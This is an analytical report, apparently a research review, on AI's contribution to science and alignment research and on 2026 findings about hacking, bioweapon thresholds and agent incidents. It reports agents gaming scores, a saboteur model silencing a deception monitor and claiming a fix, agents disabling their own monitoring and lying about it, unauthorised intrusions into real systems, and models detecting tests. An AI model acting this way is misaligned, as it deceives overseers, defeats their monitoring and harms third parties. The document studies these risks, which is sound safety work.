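| Backlog of untested hypotheses shrank | about 25% |
| AI encourages safer projects in their own work | nearly half |

Scientists who saved time with AI reported saving an average of nearly seven hours a week, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026). If the other quarter of scientists neither saved nor lost time, the average for everyone would be about 5.2 hours, enough to get about 13% more work done in a 40-hour week. By comparison, the median estimate among Anthropic's staff was that Claude Opus 4.6 doubled their output.

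Among scientists who saved time by using AI, 89% spent more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output, and 46% spent more than a quarter. It isn't clear whether the seven hours saved already exclude time spent checking. If they don't, someone who spends a quarter of them on checking saves about five hours.

A larger problem is that these savings depend on scientists' guesses about how long the work would have taken without AI. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial overestimated that time by a factor of about 1.5. Suppose a scientist spends 10 hours a week on tasks with AI and believes they would have taken 16.9 hours without it. If the scientist is wrong by the same factor, the tasks would have taken about 11.3 hours, and AI saved 1.3 hours instead of 6.9. Scientists may judge better than those programmers, but the survey can't show whether they do. Respondents also came from online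 panels, so frequent AI users may be overrepresented, as Hall points out.

The backlog figures fit the idea that models produce ideas faster than laboratories can test them, but a backlog could also grow for other reasons, such as a cut in the budget for experiments. The survey also didn't measure the quality of the untested hypotheses. Mihai Codreanu told Gamble (*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, 2026) that many of them seemed worth considering. If so, the growing backlog is a sign that models are useful and that laboratories can't keep up, but if most of the ideas are poor, the main problem is sorting the good ones from the bad.

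Laboratory work is the main obstacle for only some scientists. When scientists named their biggest constraint, 24% chose physical experiments and data collection, the most common answer. In the physical sciences and engineering, 30% did, according to DeepTech.

### Why the whole project speeds up less

Suppose a research project takes ten months. Half of that time goes to reading, planning, analysis and writing, and the other half goes to experiments. If a model makes the first half ten times faster and leaves the experiments unchanged, the project takes half a month plus five months. It is therefore 10/5.5, or about 1.8, times as fast. In general,

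overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

where f is the share of the time that AI affects and s is how much faster that share becomes. Even if the first half took no time at all, the project would be only twice as fast. The effect is much smaller when AI helps with a small part of the work. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, uses the example of literature review and hypothesis generation taking up 5% of a project. Doing them 100 times faster would shorten the project by less than 5%.

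*When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) extends this reasoning by assuming that AI can do almost all computer-based scientific work better, faster and more cheaply than people can. It argues that progress would then depend on choosing what to test, getting physical evidence and deciding which results to trust.

The calculation assumes that the experiments take as long as before, which need not be true. A model that picks better experiments could reduce the number a project needs, while a model that suggests many plausible but wrong ideas could increase it. In the same ten-month project, with the other half again cut to half a month:

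| Time spent on experiments | Whole project | Overall speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 months | 3 months | 3.3 times as fast |
| 5 months | 5.5 months | 1.8 times as fast |
| 7.5 months | 8 months | 1.25 times as fast |
| 10 months | 10.5 months | slightly slower |

The quality of a model's suggestions can therefore matter more than its speed. One way to run fewer experiments is to predict their results. OpenAI tests whether models can connect a change in a real laboratory protocol with its effect. Its *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* reports that GPT-Rosalind, the company's life sciences model, scored 63.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 55.8%. With scores like these, a scientist would still want to run most of the experiments.

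AI can also speed up some of the testing. Researchers often struggle to find enough patients for clinical trials, and *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes AI systems that search health records for suitable people. But faster recruitment doesn't shorten the follow-up period, which can last a year or more.

### The missing trials

None of these studies randomly assigned scientists to work with or without AI and then compared their discoveries. The biology trials were randomized, but they measured whether novices could complete set tasks.

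Publication records cover far more scientists, but those scientists chose for themselves whether to use AI. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared papers that used AI with papers that didn't. A later version in *Nature* covered 41 million papers, and Requarth (2026) reports its figures in *AI won't fix a broken system*. Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as others and received nearly five times as many citations. But ambitious or well-funded scientists may be more likely to adopt new tools, and they would probably have published more anyway. More papers also don't necessarily mean more progress. The range of topics scientists studied shrank by nearly 5%, which fits the survey's finding that AI leads many of them to choose safer projects.

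Developers' records show what scientists use models for, but not how the work would have gone without them. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analyzed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's messages. In an accompanying survey, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, but the respondents had all enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers. The economists and machine-learning experts who made forecasts for METR's 2025 trial had also expected AI to save a lot of time.

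A better test would randomly give some laboratories access to models, then count a few years later how many of each group's findings other scientists had reproduced. It would be even slower than the novice studies, and its models would be long out of date by the time it ended.

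## What models contributed to alignment and interpretability research

Most alignment experiments run on computers, so lab work doesn't slow them as it does biology research. An agent can train a small model, test it and start on another idea within an hour. Alignment is also the field where help matters most to anyone who hopes to pause AI development while models are useful but not yet dangerous. By August 2026, agents had beaten human researchers on alignment problems that could be scored numerically, though the comparisons gave the agents an advantage. Agents were also helping people find hidden flaws in models. There was little evidence that they could do the conceptual part of the research.

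Earlier efforts automated a single step of the research. In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 for interpretability, the study of how models work internally, following a procedure designed entirely by people. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of what each neuron in an older model, GPT-2, responded to, then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activity on other text. OpenAI scored each explanation by how well the prediction matched the neuron's actual activity, and most scored poorly.

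### Auditing agents

An alignment audit is a search for bad tendencies in a model, such as flattery or a hidden goal. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* introduced three agents that do parts of this work. Researchers tested the agents on models with planted flaws, so they knew what the agents should find.

| Agent | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator | Discover the secret goal of a model trained to hide it | 13% of attempts succeeded, or 42% when many agents pooled their findings |
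| Evaluation builder | Write and run a test for a behavior that a researcher names | 88% of runs distinguished models with the behavior from models without it |
| Red-teamer | Hold hundreds of conversations to look for unspecified problems | Found 7 of 10 planted behaviors |

The red-teamer needed human help to find the seven behaviors, because a person had to review the many suspicious conversations it produced. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment*, the agents had trouble with subtle flaws, including deliberately poor research work. That is a serious weakness if developers plan to hand alignment research to the models they are auditing.

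The investigator agent tended to fixate on its first hypothesis. If each attempt had an independent 13% chance of success, at least one of four attempts would succeed 43% of the time (1 − 0.87⁴). Pooling the results of many agents succeeded only 42% of the time, so the agents probably repeated each other's mistakes, or the pooling step sometimes missed the right answer. Anthropic had also used the same hidden-goal model while developing the agent, which may have inflated its score.

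Interpretability tools were important to the investigator's success, but they may help less with other models. *AuditBench* (2026) provides a broader test, with 56 models that Anthropic released after planting hidden behaviors in them. There are 14 such behaviors, including self-promotion and secret geopolitical loyalties. An auditing agent did best on these models with tools that examine only what a model writes. Its success also depended on how the researchers had trained the behavior into the model, so a good result on planted flaws may not carry over to flaws that arise by accident.

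### A blind test with three saboteurs

Anthropic uses existing Claude models to write research code, generate training data and help audit new models. A model that sabotaged this work could make the next model less safe. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Anthropic's audits would detect such a model.

Researchers trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic and prepared two harmless versions for comparison. In one test, a version trained to sabotage had to repair a crashing program that monitored other models for deception. The model made the program's detection functions return nothing and reported that the program was fixed.

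An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher who didn't know which models were saboteurs then had two hours to review the results. He classified all five models correctly and was more than 97% sure of each saboteur. Guessing by coin flip would get all five right 1 time in 32.

The agent's own report and average scores exposed only one saboteur. The agent usually recognized the sabotage when it rated conversations one at a time, but it lost this evidence when it condensed thousands of conversations into a summary. The harmless versions also misbehaved more than a normal Claude model, which made the saboteurs stand out less. Treutlein and colleagues note that the agent would have succeeded on its own if the saboteurs had been compared with the released Sonnet 4.5.

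The saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did, and some stated their intentions outright. The exercise is therefore good evidence that a person with an agent can catch a careless saboteur, but weak evidence that they could catch one that behaves well whenever it suspects a test.

### Agents that run whole experiments

In April 2026, Anthropic gave agents an open research problem, *weak-to-strong supervision*, in which a weak model has to train a stronger one (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). The problem is a stand-in for a future in which people supervise models more capable than themselves.

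The score was the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (best accuracy − teacher's accuracy)

The weak model is the teacher and the strong model is the student. The best accuracy is what the student reaches when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the best accuracy is 80%, a student that reaches 70% closes half the gap, so its PGR is 0.5.

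The task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000. The agents proposed ideas, ran the experiments, analyzed the results and posted their findings to a shared forum.

The agents had large advantages. They worked for 800 hours in total, while two people working eight-hour days would work 112 hours in a week. They could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so some of their gain may have come from keeping whatever happened to fit the test data. Even so, the difference between 0.23 and 0.97 is probably too large to be due to luck alone.

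The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem:

- They tried many random starting points and kept the luckiest result.
- They changed one prediction, resubmitted it and watched the score to learn the correct answer.
- On a coding task, they ran the programs to see which ones worked, which made the weak teacher unnecessary.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Limiting submissions prevented the tricks only when the limit was as strict as about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Wen and colleagues used the chat task for their main result because it was harder to game.

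The best method also worked on mathematics and coding data, but another failed on coding. The researchers then tried a method with a PGR of 0.78 on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. They tried only one way of reading the model's preferences and suspect it was too crude. They may be right, but the high score on a small model was not evidence that the method would be useful on a large one.

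### Fixing ten known failures

A follow-up in August had better protection against gaming. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten failures in small open models, one at a time. The failures included deception, compliance with jailbreaks, and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong).

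Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, described its method in a short paper and then trained the model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks, whose questions the agents never saw. A monitor rejected methods that used test data or copied the behavior of a stronger model.

A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed. The overall score was the geometric mean of these scores, so a method that made no improvement on even one benchmark scored zero overall. The best methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for exploiting flaws in a reward.

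For each of the ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had not worked on. If the methods had no real effect, this would happen about 1 time in 1,000. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, though these were still small, with at most 14 billion parameters.

The comparison with people is harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each but couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents overtook the best human idea for each failure after an average of 6.4 hours. The agents' final score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck probably inflated it.

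The size of the agents' advantage depends on which results are compared. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that agents closed 85% of the gap for deception and human ideas closed 20%. The first figure averages the best result from each of several runs, while the second averages all the human ideas. When best is compared with best, the agents did only 20% better, which implies that one researcher's untested idea closed about 68% of the gap. The agents were much cheaper, though, at about $4 an hour for model use, compared with $150 for a researcher.

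The monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same method to try to get a better score by chance. The true rate could be higher, because the monitor was another copy of Opus 4.8 and may have missed some cases.

In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. It tested more than 50 sets of training data in 60 hours. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This is the closest published result to the plan of using one model to make the next one safe, but the measure favored Sonnet 5. The model could use the automated audit that produced the final score to improve its data, and the audit covered only ten failures, while Anthropic's full training has to deal with many others.

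A later version of the paper has a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. It also adds "largely" to the claim that the methods preserved general capability.

### Engineering, scored experiments and ideas

Models contributed most clearly to engineering. They wrote the code, ran the training and repeatedly adjusted the details, much as they did in other software work. In the August study, most of the improvement came from repeating this process with known techniques. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods relied on one published approach, which trains a model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

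Agents did more of the research in experiments with a numerical score, because they also decided what to try. Researchers disagree more about how much direction agents need than about whether they can do this. In April, agents did better when people assigned each of them a different starting direction, because they otherwise converged on a few ideas. In August, starting from a researcher's idea made no difference. The August agents had a stronger model and a shared literature survey, either of which could explain the change.

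Agents could produce more original methods when Chen and colleagues required them to. A model judge rated these methods more novel than the human ideas. The methods did at least as well on the benchmarks. In the separate audit, one was much better at reducing power-seeking, but another was worse at reducing sycophancy.

People still did most of the conceptual work in both studies. They decided that weak-to-strong supervision was a reasonable stand-in for supervising superhuman models, chose the data and defined success. Wen and colleagues think the main bottleneck will now be designing evaluations that agents can work on without exploiting them. The evidence that models can help with conceptual work is mostly anecdotal. Carlsmith wrote in 2025 that models were useful partners on conceptual questions and better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates.

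### When people cannot judge the work

An agent's research is useful only if somebody can tell whether it is right. Carlsmith says people can judge this by examining the work itself or the process that produced it, as a reader might trust a textbook because of who wrote it. Researchers usually have good reason to think that a human colleague is trying to get the right answer. They have less reason to assume this of a model, which may have learned to produce whatever its graders like, so they have to check the work itself more carefully.

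Carlsmith replies that people can check much of alignment research by experiment. Researchers can train a model to have a flaw and see whether a method detects it, as in the auditing studies. They can also look inside a model, change something and observe the result, which is much easier than experimenting on a brain. If models can do large amounts of this work, they can help test ways of judging the research that experiments can't check. For instance, researchers could insert subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and see whether an AI assistant helps people find them.

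*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, argues that research agents could produce convincing but wrong evidence of safety even if none of them is trying to deceive anyone. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Models may also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. For example, an agent might put the word "scheming" in the file name of a test for scheming (secretly pursuing a hidden objective), which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

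Another concern is how to combine evidence from several papers. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model is scheming, and ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if the model is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.02%. If all ten depend on the same assumption and together amount to one piece of evidence, it falls only to 11%. Agents with the same training are likely to share assumptions, and a reviewer might not notice.

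In the saboteur exercise, the agent judged most individual conversations correctly but combined them into a misleading summary. A person caught the problem by reading the conversations, which becomes harder as the volume grows. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, estimates that 10,000 agents could write about a trillion tokens a day, roughly 10,000 times what 1,000 full-time researchers could read. Nobody has reported alignment research on that scale. The weak-to-strong study, which Lermen cites as having run thousands of agents, used nine at a time and only suggested that thousands were possible.

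Carlsmith and Bowkis and colleagues both think that alignment research requires judgment, though they reach different conclusions. Carlsmith accepts that deciding whether a model is safe is partly a conceptual task, because somebody has to judge what a collection of experiments means. He expects people to be able to do most of that themselves until they have an AI system as good as the best alignment researchers. Bowkis and colleagues think difficult judgments appear throughout the work, even in apparently routine experiments, and that a mistake could lead to the release of a dangerous model before anyone can correct it. The 2026 experiments can't settle their disagreement, because researchers chose problems where success was easy to measure.

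### Does automation favor capability research?

Lermen argues that automation will speed up capability research more than alignment research. A model can't easily fake a high score on a hard coding test, but it can behave well in an alignment test because it recognizes the test. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, the model mentioned being tested in about 1% of conversations, while measurements of its internal activity suggested it was aware of being tested in 29%. Alignment researchers also haven't settled what they should measure.

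The size of the effect depends on what share of each field's work agents can speed up. Suppose they can speed up the work that now takes 80% of people's time in capability research and 50% in alignment research. These shares are invented, and the formula is for a project whose experiments stay slow.

| Speed-up of the work agents can do | Capability research | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.7 times as fast | 1.3 times as fast |
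| 10 times | 3.6 times as fast | 1.8 times as fast |
| 100 times | 4.8 times as fast | 2.0 times as fast |

On these assumptions, the difference starts small and grows as agents improve, because the work they can't do takes up more and more of the time.

The shares could be closer, for several reasons. Capability research also involves difficult judgments, and its most important experiments can require very large training runs, which agents can't easily speed up. Carlsmith points out that alignment experiments often need much less computing power. The August agents, for example, tested each idea with half an hour of training on one chip. Companies also have a commercial interest in learning to evaluate work that is hard to score, and alignment researchers could use the same techniques.

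But those inexpensive experiments may become less representative. Chen and colleagues expect that some failures will appear only when a model works on its own for days, which would make each test slow. They worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get.

No published study has directly compared how much models speed up alignment research and capability research. Anthropic's staff survey on Opus 4.6 asked about productivity in general, and the agent experiments had no matching experiment in capability research. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents the records of a partly completed research project and testing whether they can continue it as well as people did. This test could help with the comparison if researchers ran it on projects from both fields, including some whose results were hard to judge at the time.

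The relative speed of alignment and capabilities research matters most if developers keep advancing capabilities while they work on safety. If they pause, alignment research no longer has to keep up with new models. Researchers would still have to finish the work that agents can't do or people can't check, and that work determines how long the pause would need to be.

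## Hacking, weapons and misaligned action in the 2026 danger findings

A plan to pause while models are useful but not yet dangerous depends on how dangerous the useful models already are. In 2025, developers applied stronger safeguards mostly because they could not rule out danger. In 2026, their conclusions about hacking became much firmer. Anthropic withheld a model from the public because of what it could do, and OpenAI concluded that another model had crossed OpenAI's highest threshold for hacking. The findings on biological weapons remained uncertain. During tests, models also took actions that nobody had asked for, and some of these actions affected real people.

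Testing a model without safeguards measures its *ability*, while an incident is evidence of *behavior*, meaning what a model or its user did. Residual risk also depends on the safeguards, so a developer can rate it low even for a model with a very dangerous ability.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but did not release it to the public. In testing, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Through a program called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access only to a group of organizations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work.

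Anthropic's safety policy did not require this, because it has no separate threshold for hacking, the danger that the company took most seriously. In the assessment that the policy did require, Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks remained low.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested the model, and reported continued improvement on hacking-competition problems and significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that models' hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded the faster trend. AISI could not tell whether this was a new trend or a one-time jump.

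### Exploiting flaws and finding them

Skeptics suspected Anthropic of exaggerating Mythos' hacking abilities, because GPT-5.5 had similar scores on many hacking benchmarks and its release had not led to a catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and distinguished finding a flaw in software from working out how to exploit it, both of which an attacker needs to do.

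To measure exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The two models had looked equal partly because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Several of the benchmarks were also nearly saturated and could not separate the models, although newer, harder ones could.

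The gain in finding flaws was less clear, because no public benchmark of that skill still had room for higher scores. Epoch AI instead counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organizations recorded, and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so companies were also searching much harder.

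A count 262% above the baseline is 3.6 times the baseline. If the organizations had tripled their searching (an invented figure) and the number of flaws found had risen in proportion, the model would need to be only 1.2 times as good at finding flaws to explain the rest.

Users' reports were mixed too. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already examined, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that the model was much better than those tools.

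Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws, but that earlier models had been too. Its main advantages in finding them were probably fewer false alarms and better judgment about which flaws were serious. These can matter a lot because people have to check each reported flaw before fixing it.

### A public release two months later

On June 9, nine weeks after withholding Mythos Preview, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class. It restricted the use of Claude Mythos 5, which lacked some of Fable's safeguards.

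Anthropic found Mythos 5 modestly better than Mythos Preview at hacking and far better than Claude Opus 4.8. On a benchmark of complete simulated attacks, Mythos 5 succeeded in 36.7% of runs, Mythos Preview in 29.2% and Opus 4.8 in 16.6%, according to figures Epoch AI collected.

The public release depended on safeguards instead. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5 passed some requests to a weaker model. This lowers the residual risk if the safeguards catch the harmful requests, but the public cannot get the model's full help with some legitimate security work. OpenAI made a similar choice in September with Astra, its first model at the Critical level for hacking.

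### Known weapons and novel ones

Anthropic's policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. The higher one, CB-2, concerns novel weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Until the summer of 2026, a model reached CB-2 if it could significantly help a capable group, such as a team with experts and moderate resources, develop such a weapon.

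| Model | Known weapons (CB-1) | Novel weapons (CB-2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Hard to be confident either way | Not reached |
| Mythos 5, June | Treated as reached | Not reached, but "a much less clear judgment" |
| Mythos 5.1, later in 2026 | Reached | Not reached under a new definition, with some uncertainty |

In April, Anthropic asked more than a dozen specialists to plan a catastrophic attack with Mythos Preview's help and rate how much the model added. The scale ran from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search, to 4, for rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. The median rating was 2, for specific information that saves an expert meaningful time. Two biologists gave a 3, and nobody gave a 4.

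Anthropic treated a median rating of 2 as a meaningful sign of CB-1 ability. For CB-2, it looked for a rating of 4 from at least a third of the specialists. The ratings therefore fit the lower threshold and fell well short of the higher one. The same was true of the trial in which every attack plan that biologists produced with the model had critical gaps.

An automated test gave a less reassuring result. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, had models predict how well RNA sequences would perform a function and then design better ones, a task it had already given to 57 skilled people. Mythos Preview's average score was in the top tenth of human scores for prediction and the top quarter for design, though below the best person's. Anthropic regards success on this test as necessary but not sufficient to show that a model can design novel biological sequences, an ability that could contribute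 to many kinds of threat.

The company concluded in April that the remaining risk from known weapons was "very low but not negligible", because classifiers would block dangerous requests. It judged that the risk from novel weapons would be low even if it released the model to the public, but it was substantially uncertain about this.

By June, Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This was very close to the policy's definition of CB-2, but the company concluded that the model had not reached CB-2. Anthropic had explained in April that "significantly help", taken literally, would already cover many models because they make people more productive in general. The company had meant a much larger change, like having constant access to a world-leading expert, and expected to revise the wording.

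Under the revised definition in the August risk report, a model reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic concluded that its models might significantly help the relevant groups but did not meet this definition, and later reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1.

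In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi thinks it is reasonable to treat a model substituting for experts as the main scenario, but worries that Anthropic will overlook other ways a model could help. He also argues that developers should honor a threshold even when crossing it seems harmless, because that is the purpose of committing in advance.

The warning in April makes it less likely that Anthropic changed the definition just so that Mythos 5 would fall below the threshold. But "not reached" meant different things in April and August, so the unchanged conclusion doesn't show that the models' abilities stayed the same distance from the threshold. Anthropic's descriptions of its models suggest that their abilities were getting closer to it.

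### The August risk report

Anthropic disclosed in the report, published on August 14, that the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons had not been running on the platforms where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. The lapse lasted eleven months, from May 2025, when the company first applied its ASL-3 safeguards, to April 2026.

About 50,000 people had access to the platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting intended for internal use had turned off the blocking and the logging. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of them had no screening that could stop even someone with basic training who wanted to make a weapon.

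Anthropic then used Claude Sonnet 5 to search the human side of all the conversations, and the model flagged 1,197 as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few could have served either a harmful or a legitimate purpose.

The missing classifiers probably did little harm, but they undermine Anthropic's February rating of the residual risk from known weapons as very low. The classifiers were still off at that time, and Anthropic had not considered these platforms. It has now raised the February rating from very low to low because its estimate of the protection around the models changed, though their abilities were the same as before. Anthropic also now thinks it more likely that it has other gaps of this kind that it doesn't know about.

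In a second lapse, a few contractors exploited a flaw to get access to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks they could use Mythos Preview, a stronger model than the one in the first lapse, without the classifiers that block biological requests. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and cut off the access within 90 minutes.

The August report also raised the risk rating for misaligned action in high-stakes settings to low. In April, Anthropic had called this risk very low but higher than for previous models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* attributes the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. The Next Web reports that Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but raised the rating to allow for uncertainty. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), two of the four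 ratings got worse, and neither rose above low.

Outside checks on these ratings were limited. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work for METR as relatively lightweight. They had only the internal version of the report, so they could examine Anthropic's argument but not search its records for incidents it had missed. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted the review, but it made no redactions.

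Anthropic also gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal messages and documents and had it review the section. The model wrote that the section was largely faithful but that one part was "more reassuring than the full record supports". Its review also criticized Anthropic for completely redacting one of the most informative incidents. A model's opinion of its developer's safety report is weak evidence of safety, but specific criticisms like these are useful because people can check them.

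### Agents that went beyond their tests

By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents misbehaved, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June, one agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. The government learned of this only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

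Four days after the Fortune count, OpenAI described two agents that had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One then falsely denied doing so. ABC News reports in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that OpenAI thought the agents might simply have been too persistent, but had no satisfying explanation.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents Anthropic found in which a Claude model gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems during a hacking test. According to the test instructions, the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet.

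Anthropic found three of these incidents by searching about 141,000 test transcripts. The fourth was in transcripts that search had missed. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked as if they might involve internet access, and found nothing else as serious. thezvi sees reason to doubt that Anthropic's routine monitoring would catch a problem, because the company had not noticed the internet access until the incidents at OpenAI led it to look.

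In the most closely studied incident, AISI ran 122 tests of seven models on simulated company networks in late July and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5, with its hacking safeguards off, took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs.

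If those 43 runs are among the 122, only one of the other 79 included an unsanctioned action. Mythos 5 therefore seems to have been much more prone to such actions than the other models as a group. AISI's test combined a hacking goal, internet access and no safeguards, so 21% is not a general rate of misbehavior. In Anthropic's search of 141,000 transcripts, which covered a much wider range of conditions, only three runs led to incidents.

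Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the test in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) to find out why the model had tried to attack people unconnected to the test. Mythos 5 often reasoned, for invalid reasons, that these people were part of the simulation. But it also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people, so a mistaken belief about the test can't fully explain its behavior. The researchers found similar but less pronounced results in other companies' models.

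UK AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests after the incident, which showed that testing a dangerous ability under realistic conditions can itself be a risk. By October 1 it had restricted internet access, added live monitoring and resumed most of its testing, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

### Misuse of less capable models

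Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos models.

In most of the hacking operations, AI agents carried out or coordinated much of the work, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organizations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. In another operation, attackers used one stolen credential to gain full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic concludes that individuals can now sustain campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier.

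These cases show that attackers found the models useful, which no test can establish, but they don't measure uplift because nobody knows what the attackers would have achieved without Claude. Anthropic also chose the most notable cases, and it can see only activity on its own service. Still, much of the help came from models well below the class Anthropic had thought too dangerous to release.

No Mythos-class models appeared in the hacking cases, which is consistent with effective safeguards. But Fable 5 had been public for less than three months when the period ended, and attackers who avoid detection don't appear in such a report.

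The report also includes five cases of possible biological misuse, in which Anthropic could not determine what the users intended. One involved a request for help making a virus more harmful, according to WDBO, an American news outlet. Researchers who study how diseases spread may ask similar questions. The cases are evidence that people seek this kind of help, but not that any of them was close to having a weapon.

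### Models that suspect a test

The safety ratings for misaligned action rely partly on models behaving in ordinary use as they do in tests, which is harder to assume if a model can tell the two apart. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one of the institute's pre-release tests, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment test.

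Anthropic's own figures are lower but measure something else. It found internal signs of awareness in 29% of Mythos Preview's conversations. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* says these signs were most common in the scenarios that matter most for loss of control, such as those in which a model might resist shutdown.

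For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used a stricter standard, counting a conversation only if the model's internal activity connected its awareness of being evaluated to a choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the share was 43%, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic did not report how the awareness had changed those choices, so readers can't tell how far to discount the results.

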